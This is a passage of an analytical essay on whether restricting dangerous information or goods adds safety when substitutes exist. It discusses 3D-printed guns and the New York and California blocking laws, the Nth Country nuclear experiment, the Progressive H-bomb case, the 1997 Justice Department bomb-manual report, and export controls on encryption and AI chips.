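The hardest problem is telling whether printed guns add to the total or replace other guns. Suppose police in one city recover 100 guns made from kits in one year, then 40 kit guns and 60 printed ones two years later. The total number of homemade guns recovered has not changed. If police had instead recovered 100 kit guns and 60 printed ones in the later year, the printed guns might be additional, or they might have replaced factory guns that nobody was counting.

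To tell whether printed guns add to the supply of guns or replace other kinds, police would have to record how each gun they recover was made and publish the count next to the totals for factory guns and kits from the same place. It would also help to know whether each owner could have passed a background check, and researchers could ask prisoners which guns they had tried to get first. The best evidence would come from comparing places that restricted the same source of guns at different times, because better reporting could not easily explain a shift that followed each restriction. Little of this evidence exists yet. Everytown itself calls the collection of data on printed guns from crimes "nascent".

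### When kits became scarce

The United States has nevertheless run something close to that experiment. In 2022 the federal firearms agency, ATF, issued a rule that treats many kits for homemade guns as firearms, so sellers must put serial numbers on them and run background checks on buyers. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in March 2025. Everytown says the rule and new state laws reduced the number of kit guns involved in crime, and that people who wanted to evade the law then turned to printers.

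If this is right, it counts partly against the case for uplift. A criminal who prints a gun because he can no longer buy a kit is regaining an ability he had before. His printed gun adds to harm only compared with a world where kits are restricted and printers don't exist. That baseline is reasonable for a legislator who has just restricted kits, but it differs from conditions in 2019.

The timing only partly fits. Printed-gun cases jumped in 2021, a year before ATF acted, and they also jumped in Europe, where an American rule about kits can hardly have caused the rise. Better designs were spreading at the same time. The restriction on kits may have sped up a change already under way.

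Figures from California, though only a rough check, suggest that the switch from kits to printed guns has been incomplete. Police there recovered 17% fewer ghost guns (guns without serial numbers) in crimes in 2025 than the year before, and 37% fewer than in 2021, according to the governor's office in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). But Everytown's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026) describes growing recoveries of printed guns across the state. If everyone who lost access to a kit had printed a gun instead, total ghost gun recoveries should not have fallen by more than a third.

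Police can recover more printed guns even as they recover fewer ghost guns overall. In an invented example, they recover 1,000 ghost guns at the start, 10 of them printed, and 630 later, 110 of them printed. Printed guns rise by 1,000% while the total falls by 37%. The number of other ghost guns falls by 470, from 990 to 520, while the number of printed guns rises by 100. If nothing else changed, printed guns could have replaced at most about a fifth of the 470 guns that police no longer recover.

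Gun homicides in California fell by 19% in 2025, and ghost guns fell by 17%. That year's decline in ghost guns may reflect less violence overall, and there is no sign that they became a smaller part of it. The longer fall since 2021 is better evidence, but the state would have to publish separate figures for printed guns before real numbers could replace the invented ones. A partial switch would fit the pattern in ordinary crime, where Guerette and Bowers found displacement in about a quarter of their observations.

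Harm can also fall even when everyone who loses access to one weapon switches to another. If every person who loses access to a semi-automatic pistol makes a single-shot gun instead, the number of armed people stays the same, but each of them can do less harm.

Teenagers are perhaps the group least likely to find another gun if they can't get a printed one. They can't legally buy a handgun from a shop and few have a metal workshop, but some have a printer at home or at school. Everytown lists a 14-year-old in Detroit who ran a printed-gun business from his house, and a 13-year-old in Seattle who got a gun from a 14-year-old maker. In Des Moines, prosecutors charged a 16-year-old with attempted murder over a shooting with a printed gun. American teenagers also steal guns and get them from older friends, so these cases don't prove uplift either. But a 13-year-old who can get a gun from a classmate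 doesn't have to deal with an adult criminal, and that does look like a new route.

### The killing of Brian Thompson

In December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in New York. Police say the killer probably used a printed gun. Everytown describes a homemade weapon with a printed frame and a printed silencer, and says many Americans first heard of printed guns because of this case.

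This is weak evidence of uplift, because a gun with a printed frame is about as deadly as one from a shop. An adult with a clean record could have bought the shop version in much of the country. Someone who wanted to avoid a background check could have looked for a private seller, because federal law requires only licensed dealers to run checks.

The printer would mainly have provided secrecy, since no dealer would have had a record of a sale and no private seller could have remembered the buyer's face. A missing serial number helps a killer most when he leaves the gun behind and escapes, because police who find the suspect and the gun together have much less need of the number.

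Printing the silencer may have been a larger gain than printing the gun. Federal law requires ATF approval to own a silencer, so a person in a hurry cannot just buy one from a shop, and a silencer makes it harder for bystanders to tell where a shot came from. A fair test would compare a printed silencer with one made by hand or bought illegally, but nobody has published that comparison for this case.

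Other cases offer only limited evidence about whether the killer would have acted without a printer. Anders Breivik and Brenton Tarrant both worried that buying guns might alert the police, but bought them anyway. Shinzo Abe's killer used a gun far cruder than a printed-frame pistol. But all three men were determined, and we would not know about anyone who was deterred by the fear of alerting the police. At most, these cases support the conclusion that a person set on killing one particular victim has several ways to get a gun, especially in the United States.

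### What New York and California require

New York's governor signed the first law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). It creates crimes for using printers to make ghost guns and gun components. It also forbids anyone to sell or deliver a printer in the state unless it has blocking technology, according to the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026). This technology is hardware or software that checks each file before printing and refuses those that would produce a gun or an illegal gun part.

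The ban has no fixed start date. The companion section, the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), requires the state to convene a group of experts within 90 days of the law taking effect. The group has a year to recommend standards, officials then have nine months to issue rules, and the ban starts a year after that. If every step takes all the time allowed, the process lasts about three years, which agrees with Lieb's report that the mandate would not begin until 2029. If the experts decide that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state need not write any rules until they find that it is.

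California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2047 on 26 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), makes the sales ban conditional on a technical standard. From July 2027 at the latest, the state's Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM International, a private standards body, has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has 24 months to publish guidance, and the ban begins a year later. If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department may stop checking. The ban could therefore start as late as mid-2032, or not at all.

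| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Printers, and computer-controlled machines that cut material away | Printers |
| Items to block | Guns, unfinished frames, major gun components, devices for automatic fire | Guns and devices for automatic fire |
| Start of the sales ban | One year after the state issues rules | One year after the state publishes guidance |
| What could prevent it | A finding that blocking is not feasible | No suitable ASTM standard |
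| Exemptions | Buyers with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, if the attorney general approves | Printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry; the department may add others |
| Penalties in the section | $5,000 per product for gun-industry sellers; court orders and private lawsuits | None named |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026) describes a much tougher June version of the California bill, which would have banned sales from 1 December 2029 whether or not ASTM had acted, with civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. It would also have made it a crime to disable the blocking in order to make guns. But its exemptions were wider, covering printers sold only to aerospace, biomedical, automotive and engineering firms, and private resale of older machines. By the end of August legislators had dropped the fixed date,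 the crime and most of the exemptions.

Neither law applies to a printer that its owner already has and keeps, so people who want to print guns in 2030 will be able to use a 2025 printer if it still works.

### What the two sides argue about

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the California bill, said it "stops these weapons at the source" (*Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates*, 2026). She objects to printed guns because they have no serial number or paper trail. In her statement to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, she cites an Everytown figure that recoveries of printed guns rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024. The statement doesn't give the number of guns recovered, so the rise could be from 10 to 110 or from 1,000 to 11,000.

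The same statement describes a raid in Santa Rosa where police seized three printers and 167 guns, 150 of them with "obliterated" serial numbers. A freshly printed frame has no serial number to remove. If the description is accurate, about 90% of the guns were therefore probably factory-made and had their numbers filed off, which is the old way of making a gun hard to trace. The raid is better evidence of the harm that was already possible without printers than of the harm printers add.

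Opponents mostly argue that the laws will burden ordinary users. In *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Mir (2026) calls New York's mandate surveillance and censorship and worries about its effects on artists, researchers, engineers and hobbyists. Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* reports a warning from the electronics company Adafruit about the law's effects on schools, libraries, hospitals and small businesses. Techdirt describes the law as covering every printer operating in the state, but the enacted section covers only sale and delivery.

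False alarms are a serious worry because gun parts must be a tiny fraction of what people print. Suppose one print job in 10,000 is a gun part, and the software catches it but also wrongly stops 1% of everything else. It would then block about 100 harmless objects for each gun part. Udinmwen (2026), in *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing*, also warns that such software could mistake ordinary machine parts for gun components. A salesman for a shape-recognition software company, who has an obvious interest in promoting the method, told Lieb that it is mature and ready to use.

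The other main objection is that the laws will fail. Decker's association supports both laws, but he told Lieb "it's not going to work" because criminals will alter the designs or print elsewhere. The California Legislature's *AB 2047*, an Assembly committee analysis, also records the objection that the bill is unlikely to reduce the spread of ghost guns.

These disputes are easier to follow if one writes the effect of a blocking law as a product:

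guns prevented = G × c × b × r

G is the number of guns that people would otherwise print in a year, c is the share of those guns that they would make on printers with blocking technology, and b is the share of those that the software stops. The last factor, r, is the share of people stopped by the software who do not get a comparable gun another way. Suppose people would otherwise print 1,000 guns, half of them on printers with blocking technology, and the software stops 60% of those. If half the people it stops get a comparable gun another way, the law prevents 150 guns. If nine in ten do, it prevents 30.

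Supporters talk mainly about G, which they believe is growing fast. Decker's objection concerns c and b. The hardware-store argument is entirely about r, and it has come up surprisingly little in the public dispute over these laws. Opponents who say that criminals will evade the software are predicting that people will keep printing guns, not that they could make guns just as well by hand.

Everytown comes closest to arguing from uplift. Its paper quotes an expert who says printing has greatly reduced the cost and skill needed to make a gun, a direct comparison with older methods. Its point about kits also bears on r, because someone the software stops has fewer alternatives if kits are hard to get. In Farrar's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, police raise the related worry that printers help people who could not legally obtain a gun. But this compares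 printing with legal purchase, and many such people already have illegal ways to get a gun.

A single estimate of r would not be enough for both laws, because they also cover devices for automatic fire. For these devices, r depends on how easily the buyer can get a metal one from a trafficker. It may be high for a teenager and close to zero for a gang member with a regular supplier.

One provision of New York's law makes sense mainly as a response to substitution. It defines "three-dimensional printer" broadly enough to include computer-controlled milling machines, which can also make gun parts from a digital file, by cutting them out of solid material. California's civil code lists milling machines separately from printers, and the state's new law covers only printers. A Californian whose new printer has software that blocks gun parts could therefore buy a milling machine without it, if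 he could afford one and learn to use it.

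## Bomb-making information that was already public

Information in a library only helps a reader who can find it, tell that it is correct and act on it. Publishing dangerous facts may therefore add to the risk even when, as publishers often reply, anyone could have found them there. American officials have been trying since the 1960s to judge how much those three steps matter, beginning with a secret experiment on nuclear weapons.

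### The Nth Country Experiment

By early 1964 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American analysts wondered how many more would follow, a question they called the "Nth country problem". That spring the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb without using secret information. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left for a regular job at the laboratory in 1966. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group, has collected the declassified records of the project.

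The rules called for a weapon with a "militarily significant" explosive force, enough that a few copies would give a small country real influence in its foreign relations. The physicists could read anything public and use the laboratory's computers. They had to communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because a raised eyebrow in conversation might have shown them they were on the right track. The organisers evidently thought that an expert's reaction could help even if it contained no new facts.

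Dobson and Selden expected the work to take a year, but it took about three. They finished their final draft in December 1966, and the laboratory held a "hypothetical test" the following April. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report on the experiment, told them their bomb would have been roughly as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

Outsiders have to take the laboratory's word for this. The government has confirmed that the physicists used only unclassified sources and that they succeeded, but its reviewers removed the main conclusions and most of the design before releasing the reports. They also removed the bibliography, although it listed public sources, presumably because it would save somebody a long search.

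The physicists were also unusually able. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they couldn't, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The experiment is therefore good evidence about governments that can hire such people, but much weaker evidence about terrorist groups. Selden said decades later that terrorists could do it only if they were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

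Three years is also not a reliable estimate of how long the work would take. The physicists chose a harder kind of weapon partly because it was a more interesting problem, and they could have finished much sooner with a different one. Two reviewers of the experiment pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results. But a weaker team might have taken ten years or failed.

The experiment also had no control group, unlike some later trials of AI chatbots and biological weapons. A second team of equal ability, with access to the secret files, would have shown how much delay secrecy caused. If that team had finished in six months, secrecy would have added about two and a half years, but if it had also taken three years, secrecy would have added very little. A team restricted to books from before 1945 would have shown how much the technical literature published since the war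 had helped. Dobson and his colleagues thought it had helped, as had knowing that a bomb could be built. With only one team, the laboratory got a baseline for what capable people could do with public information, but it couldn't measure uplift, which requires a comparison.

Even with a design based on public information, a rich and determined state still had to make the nuclear material, which was the most expensive obstacle. According to an appendix to the laboratory's report, the facilities would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run with a staff of several hundred. The National Security Archive still considers access to this material the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Builders also need what sociologists call tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing a job and working with others who can do it. Frank made a similar point when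 he rejected the popular idea that one country could pass the secret of the bomb to another on a few sheets of paper.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Dobson and Selden saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, without testing one. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the US Department of Energy to check the accuracy of an article explaining how such a bomb works. The writer, freelance journalist Howard Morland, said all his sources were unclassified. Officials replied that a significant part of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and on 8 March the government sued to stop publication.

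The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which forbids people to disclose secret data on nuclear weapons if they have "reason to believe" it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign country. According to Judge Warren's summary of the arguments in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the government claimed that it could classify even public facts once someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them, if the result was dangerous enough. It also claimed that the core of the article had never been public. The magazine answered that any diligent person could find the information and that other countries already had it or could get it.

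A collection of public facts can add a great deal, even though it contains nothing that wasn't already public. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people want to follow some dangerous instructions.

| | Scattered facts | Reliable compilation |
|---|---|---|
| People who look | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who find the facts | 50% | 90% |
| Share of those who can tell which facts are right | 20% | 80% |
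| Share of those who can act on them | 10% | 10% |
| People who succeed | 10 | 72 |

About seven times as many people succeed, even though the compiler has added no new facts. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people who need help finding the facts tend to be worse at using them. If nobody can complete the last step, for example because nobody can get the materials, the compilation doesn't increase the number of people who succeed.

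Warren accepted both of the government's claims. He found that the article contained vital concepts that were not in the public literature, as the physicist Hans Bethe had said in a sworn statement. He also wrote that Morland had needed expertise to pick out the relevant public facts and ask the right questions. As an example of what a gifted reader can do, he mentioned the scientist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the force of the first nuclear explosion from a magazine photograph. Very few of the millions of people who could see that photograph could have done the same.

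He also conceded, in the magazine's favor, that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because it takes a large, sophisticated industry and a group of talented scientists. But he worried that a medium-sized country might build one sooner if the article helped it avoid "blind alleys". He noted that French physicists in the late 1930s overlooked an elementary point about chain reactions, and that no other nuclear physicist noticed the mistake for about a year.

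This argument about time is reasonable. If a country would need ten years without the article and eight with it, it gets the bomb either way, but the world spends two more years with another country that has it. However, Warren had no estimate of how many years the article would save.

Some of Warren's other evidence was weaker. He observed that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb, 26 years after the first American test, and took this as a sign that the information was not so easy to get. But many countries didn't want the bomb or couldn't afford one, and Warren thought a large industry was essential to building it. The number would be evidence against the magazine only if some countries had tried and failed because they lacked a design.

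A "disparity of risk" decided the matter for Warren. If he wrongly stopped the magazine from publishing, the error could be corrected later, but wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". On 26 March he issued an injunction that was, as far as he knew, the first of its kind in American history.

Warren was relying almost entirely on h, the harm per success in the formula for expected harm. When h is as large as a nuclear war, even a very small increase in probability can justify a restriction. But the same reasoning would justify banning many physics textbooks, which must help weapons programmes at least slightly. A large potential harm is therefore a good reason to estimate how much a publication adds to the risk, rather than to restrict it without an estimate.

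The magazine soon had a better argument. Officials had mistakenly declassified two secret weapons reports, which had been on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, for several years. Both sides agreed that one of the reports contained the essential secret. Warren still refused to lift the injunction. In June, in a second *United States v. Progressive, Inc* opinion (1979), he wrote that the officials' mistake did not legally put the reports in the public domain, and that he could not tell whether any foreign scientist or agent had read them.

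The legal status of the reports makes no difference to the marginal-uplift test. The result depends on whether anyone had read them, and nobody knew who had visited the library. If a foreign scientist had copied them, his country had the secret whatever an American court decided. But if nobody had opened them, they had given no one any new ability, even though any visitor could have read them.

Warren also dismissed several recent newspaper and magazine articles that touched on the right ideas, because they were speculative and vague. He had a point, since a weapons programme can waste years on a wrong guess. But the lawsuit made the right guess easier to recognise, because it told the public that Morland's article was accurate enough to be dangerous. That was close to the confirmation the magazine had asked for in February.

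According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory then wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, wrote his own account in a letter to another senator, and copies reached several newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on Sunday 16 September.

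The government dropped the case the next day. Its spokesman said that Hansen's letter had made the case moot by exposing the three concepts the government was trying to protect, according to The Daily Collegian's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979). Administration sources thought Hansen was more accurate than Morland. *The Progressive* published its article in November. Its editor said the magazine had spent at least $150,000 on the case, The Harvard Crimson reported in *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*.

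Hansen's letter supports the magazine's case but doesn't prove that the secret had been public all along. Hansen was a second amateur who worked out the same things as Morland, and a lawyer for the magazine said that it had not given him Morland's research. But his letter came out after six months of publicity about the case, so Hansen, unlike Morland, had the help of knowing that there was something to find and that an outsider had found it.

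The government said it dropped the case because an injunction against one magazine could not protect what a newspaper had already printed. Its spokesman still maintained that the newspaper's disclosure had hurt the United States by making it easier for other countries to get a hydrogen bomb. If he was right, absolute risk rose that Sunday, while the marginal risk of Morland's article fell to almost nothing. Any publisher who comes second can argue that it added little risk, however much harm the first one did.

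### What the Justice Department found in 1997

Ordinary bombs are a harder case for anyone who wants to restrict information, because the instructions and many of the materials are common. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted directions for a similar bomb on the internet. The Senate soon approved a proposal by Senator Dianne Feinstein to punish people who spread such information for criminal purposes, but in April 1996 House and Senate negotiators replaced it with an order for a study. The Department of Justice (1997) delivered the results a year later.

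The Department concluded that anyone who was interested could easily get detailed bomb-making instructions. A quick search of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications mostly about making bombs or similar weapons. The FBI's explosives unit had another 48, and a single website listed more than 110 texts. Similar information appeared in manuals for soldiers, farmers and road builders.

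But the Department didn't vouch for the accuracy of those texts, and some were probably wrong. One member of an online discussion group complained that a recipe posted there had nearly blown his arms off. A reader who can't tell good instructions from bad ones may injure himself before he can attack anyone. In 1996, two Massachusetts boys, aged 11 and 14, were badly burned while following instructions from the internet. Information can therefore add to harm even when the reader doesn't want to attack anyone.

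The evidence about crimes was mostly circumstantial. ATF reported that, between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered instructions that the suspects had got from the internet. The Department did not compare these figures with the total number of bombings, so they don't show how common this was.

The Department considered a manual found in a suspect's house strong circumstantial evidence that he had used it, though it was not proof. In a few cases the evidence was more direct. A suspect in Kansas admitted that he had based his device on a magazine's account of an earlier murder, and three people in Oklahoma were following a manual when the FBI arrested them. These suspects clearly used the instructions, but they may not have needed those particular ones, since many others were available. Police were also unlikely to hear of anyone who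 gave up because he couldn't find or understand a manual.

Bombings in the United States had increased almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the FBI had not compared the rise with the spread of bomb-making instructions. The Department said it had no data on what percentage of the increase, "if any", came from the greater availability of this information. It still expected the information to keep playing a "significant role" in future attacks.

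The Department knew of nobody who had built a working nuclear device from public information, but people had used such information in threats. Of the roughly 117 nuclear threats the Department had counted since 1970, about half included sketches, information or phrases from public sources, including thrillers, which presumably made them more convincing. An estimate of uplift based only on working bombs would be zero, and would leave out any help the information gave to extortion.

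The Department also applied something very like the marginal-uplift test to its own report. Its officials considered whether naming and quoting some of the texts would help potential bombers, and decided that this would "create no additional risk" because the information was already so easy to find. That decision and the warning about a "significant role" can both be right, because when fifty manuals are available, a fifty-first adds almost nothing, even though all of them together may add a lot. Someone who judged the manuals one at a time would approve every one and overlook their combined effect.

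Measuring what the whole collection of public bomb-making information adds would require comparing today's world with one that had none of this information. No law could create that world without also covering encyclopedias and the manuals that engineers and soldiers need. The baseline for any realistic law therefore includes a great deal of public information.

In 1979 the same department had argued that a compilation of public facts was itself dangerous. Its case was stronger then, because the published hints about the hydrogen bomb were scattered and mostly vague, whereas by 1997 a would-be bomber could find whole manuals in one place.

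### A law about intent

The Department recommended a new law against spreading bomb-making instructions, even though they were already widely available, because existing law did not cover some people who deliberately helped criminals. Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime. The general law on aiding a crime applies only if the crime takes place, so someone who taught a bomber might escape it if police stopped the attack. Existing law also left a gap for someone who knew that the person asking for instructions planned a crime but did not care whether it happened.

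The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech, ruled out a general ban on the information. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court had held that the government can rarely punish people for publishing true information that they obtained lawfully. If the same information is available elsewhere, a ban achieves too little to justify restricting speech. This constitutional reasoning is close to the marginal-uplift test, and some recent AI laws similarly exempt information that is already public.

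The Department argued that this protection does not extend to helping a particular criminal. In its example, an architecture professor may legally show students the plans of a bank, but someone who gives the same plans to robbers in order to help them is an accomplice if the robbery takes place. He is guilty even if he copied the plans from a textbook or got them from city hall, as the robbers could have done themselves.

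Feinstein and Senator Joe Biden kept trying. In the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), Feinstein told her colleagues that the Senate had twice passed the proposal by unanimous consent and that negotiators had twice taken it out. Congress finally enacted a version in August 1999. The text, in the United States Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, makes it a crime to teach or distribute information about making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction in either of two situations:

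- The person intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence.
- The person knows that the recipient intends to use it for such a crime.

The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003).

The wording is narrower than the Senate's 1995 version, which covered anyone who knew that the information would "likely" be used for a crime. An encyclopedia publisher would almost certainly know that some reader might misuse an article on explosives, so the Department wanted the law to require knowledge of a particular person's plans. It thought a prosecutor should have to prove that the defendant was aware of a "high probability" that this person meant to commit a crime.

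A law of this kind avoids the need to measure uplift. Prosecutors have to prove what the defendant wanted or knew, but not that the information was unavailable to the recipient elsewhere, that the instructions were accurate or that anyone built a bomb. A man who photocopies a page on explosives from an encyclopedia, hoping that a friend will use it to blow up a courthouse, commits the crime even if the friend has the same encyclopedia at home. In the *Progressive* case, by contrast, the government had to persuade a judge that publishing Morland's article would help a foreign country, though it did not claim that he wanted this. Both sides filed sworn statements from experts about what the article would add to the public literature.

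Published information can also provide uplift without criminal intent, which this law does not cover. Somebody with no criminal purpose could legally publish, as far as this law is concerned, clear and reliable instructions that save thousands of would-be bombers weeks of work. Because the law punishes people for meaning to help criminals, it doesn't help an official judge whether releasing something to everyone would be dangerous.

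Intent can also be hard to prove. Most publishers of such manuals can say they write for novelists, police officers or curious readers. But after a murderer followed parts of a manual on contract killing, its publisher admitted, for the purposes of a lawsuit, that it had intended criminals to use the manual. A federal judge still ruled in 1996 that the First Amendment protected the publisher. The Department thought he was wrong about intent, and an appeals court reversed his decision in 1997.

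The part of the law about knowledge has a more practical limit. A bookseller may offer a bomb manual to the public but must refuse a customer who says he wants it for an attack. That customer can then buy it at another shop without mentioning his plans. The law can punish a seller who ignores the warning, but it does little to keep the manual from customers who hide their intent.

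## Export controls and goods that are available abroad

Unlike a law against helping criminals, an export ban has to take into account what the recipient could get elsewhere. If a government forbids its companies to sell a machine to a foreign country, and that country buys an equally good one from somebody else, the companies lose money and nobody is safer. Exporters often say this is happening, and American regulations let them try to prove it under a rule that amounts to a written version of the marginal-uplift test.

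### The rule on foreign availability

American companies need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, to export many dual-use goods. BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* lets a company argue that a control is pointless because of "foreign availability". The item has to meet all four of these criteria:

| Criterion | What it means | Examples of useful evidence |
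|---|---|---|
| Available-in-fact | The country makes the item or can get it from a third country | Sales receipts, shipping documents, an eyewitness report of the item in use |
| Non-U.S. source | The supplier is outside American jurisdiction | Names of foreign makers, lists of components and where they come from |
| Sufficient quantity | There is enough to "render the control ineffective" | Serial production, inventories, spare factory capacity |
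| Comparable quality | The item meets the specifications of the control and is alike in function, performance, service life and similar features | Samples, manuals, independent comparisons |

For China, Russia and the other countries that the rule calls "controlled", a sufficient quantity is the amount that "meets the military needs of that country", so that American sales would not add significantly to its military potential.

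The procedure has five steps:

1. A company or trade association sends BIS its evidence. One of the government's technical advisory committees can do the same, and the Secretary of Commerce can start a review without a request.
2. If the evidence is good enough, BIS announces an assessment and asks the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies what they know.
3. BIS weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation. When a company has asked for the review, the Secretary must decide within four months of its start.
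4. If the Secretary finds foreign availability, the government removes the control. Where allies share the control, the State Department first proposes the change to them.
5. The president can override the finding for six months, and for up to 12 more if he certifies that talks are progressing. During that time the government must negotiate with the supplier's country to cut off the foreign supply. If the talks fail, BIS has to drop the control.

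The last step is unusual because it treats the baseline as something a government can change. A government can sometimes persuade the other source to stop selling, but people who say "they could get it anyway" tend to assume that source will keep selling.

A company can also use the rule to challenge the refusal of a single licence. Such challenges are limited because, as with bomb manuals, many small additions can add up to a large one. The Secretary may not approve a sale on these grounds if the sale itself would make the control ineffective, and companies may not use a series of small approvals to supply the quantity that the control is meant to deny.

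### How often it has succeeded

The rule was still in the regulations in June 2026, but parts of it are outdated. Its list of controlled countries includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004, and it refers to COCOM, a Cold War export-control group that dissolved in 1994. In 2018, Congress replaced most of the law the rule was based on but left existing regulations in force. The rule covers only controls that the government imposes for national security, not those it imposes for foreign policy reasons.

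Exporters had some success with the foreign-availability procedure during the Cold War. In 1989 the Commerce Secretary, Robert Mosbacher, lifted controls on a common type of personal computer because it was available abroad, over the Defense Department's objections. The procedure has since become rare. BIS's page on the programme lists only one assessment, from 2014 and 2015. In a paperwork notice, *Submission for OMB Review*, BIS expected only two respondents, each spending 255 hours on a submission.

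The assessment on BIS's list concerned machines that etch fine patterns into computer chips. In July 2014 SEMI, a trade association for chip-equipment makers, told BIS that China was already making comparable machines, and BIS opened its assessment in September. According to the Federal Register (2015), officials consulted other agencies and exporters, then visited a company in China that made such machines and a chip factory there that used one. In February 2015 the Commerce Department announced that the Chinese machines met all four criteria. The control stayed in place at first because it carried out an international agreement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the State Department had to ask the other members to remove it.

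SEMI's claim was easier to check than most claims that a technology already exists, because it concerned one kind of machine, with a stated level of performance, in one country, and officials could go and inspect it. But one successful application doesn't show that most controls are sound. Companies rarely apply, perhaps because the controls work, or perhaps because they would rather lobby Congress than spend 255 hours collecting catalogues and sales receipts.

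### Encryption software in the 1990s

The best-known argument about foreign availability, over encryption software, took place almost entirely outside this procedure. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so longer keys are much harder to guess. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and readily allowed exports of mass-market software only if the keys had no more than 40 bits. DES, the government's own standard for civilian use, had 56-bit keys, which gives 65,536 times as many possibilities. In 1995 a French student found a 40-bit key in about eight days.

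American software companies said that foreign customers could buy strong encryption from foreign firms. Researchers who looked for foreign encryption products had counted 656 by the end of 1997. In June 1999 a team led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University reported 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of the products used strong encryption.

These surveys are good evidence that products from non-American sources existed. They are weaker evidence that those products were of comparable quality, since only about a fifth were on the list of strong ones, and a product can apply a strong method badly. The surveys also don't show how many people used the products.

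The security agencies argued both points. The Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, reported in a joint study in January 1996 that foreign products varied greatly in quality and that some gave less protection than their makers advertised. Officials also argued that little-used products were not equivalent to encryption built into popular American software.

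That second argument is stronger than it may look. Suppose that 2% of the people whose messages an agency wants to read install a separate foreign encryption program. The agency can still read messages from the other 98%. If a popular American email program then starts to encrypt everything automatically, the agency could lose the ability to read nearly all of those messages, even if the new encryption is no stronger than the foreign program's. All of these people could have encrypted their messages before, but most would never have bothered.

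But this reply works better for some targets than for others. A foreign intelligence service or a careful terrorist group would take the trouble to get a good foreign program, which for them was close to a full substitute. The control mainly preserved access to the communications of people who were careless or did not expect anyone to listen, including many ordinary businesses and private citizens.

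The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, took a middle position in its 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. Its committee distinguished stand-alone encryption products, which foreign companies sold, from general software with encryption built in, where American companies dominated. It recommended that the government relax the controls gradually without abolishing them, and make products with 56-bit DES easy to export. The committee also thought that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm because it would protect companies and individuals from criminals and spies, a kind of benefit that the marginal-uplift test leaves out.

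The formal procedure could not settle the dispute. The Commerce Department's rule did not apply to encryption while it was on the munitions list. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list, but he stated in the executive order that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products were available, and that courts could not review the facts about availability without exposing secrets. BIS's published rule still exempts those items from mandatory review of foreign availability. The agencies may well have had good secret evidence about which foreign products people used, but the exemption meant that a company with good evidence of its own could not force them to respond to it.

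In late 1998 the government allowed wider export of 56-bit products. In January 2000 it let companies export retail encryption products of any strength to most of the world after a single government review. Foreign competition was one reason among several. Online shopping needed secure payments, members of Congress were pressing for looser rules, and critics were challenging the controls in court. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation had also built a machine that found a 56-bit key in less than three days, so 56 bits no longer offered much security. Because of these other reasons, the policy change is weak evidence that foreign products had met the four criteria by then.

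### AI chips for China

Opponents of American controls now make the same argument about the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. They argue that Chinese buyers will turn to Chinese chips, especially Huawei's, and that Nvidia, the leading American designer, will lose the market for nothing.

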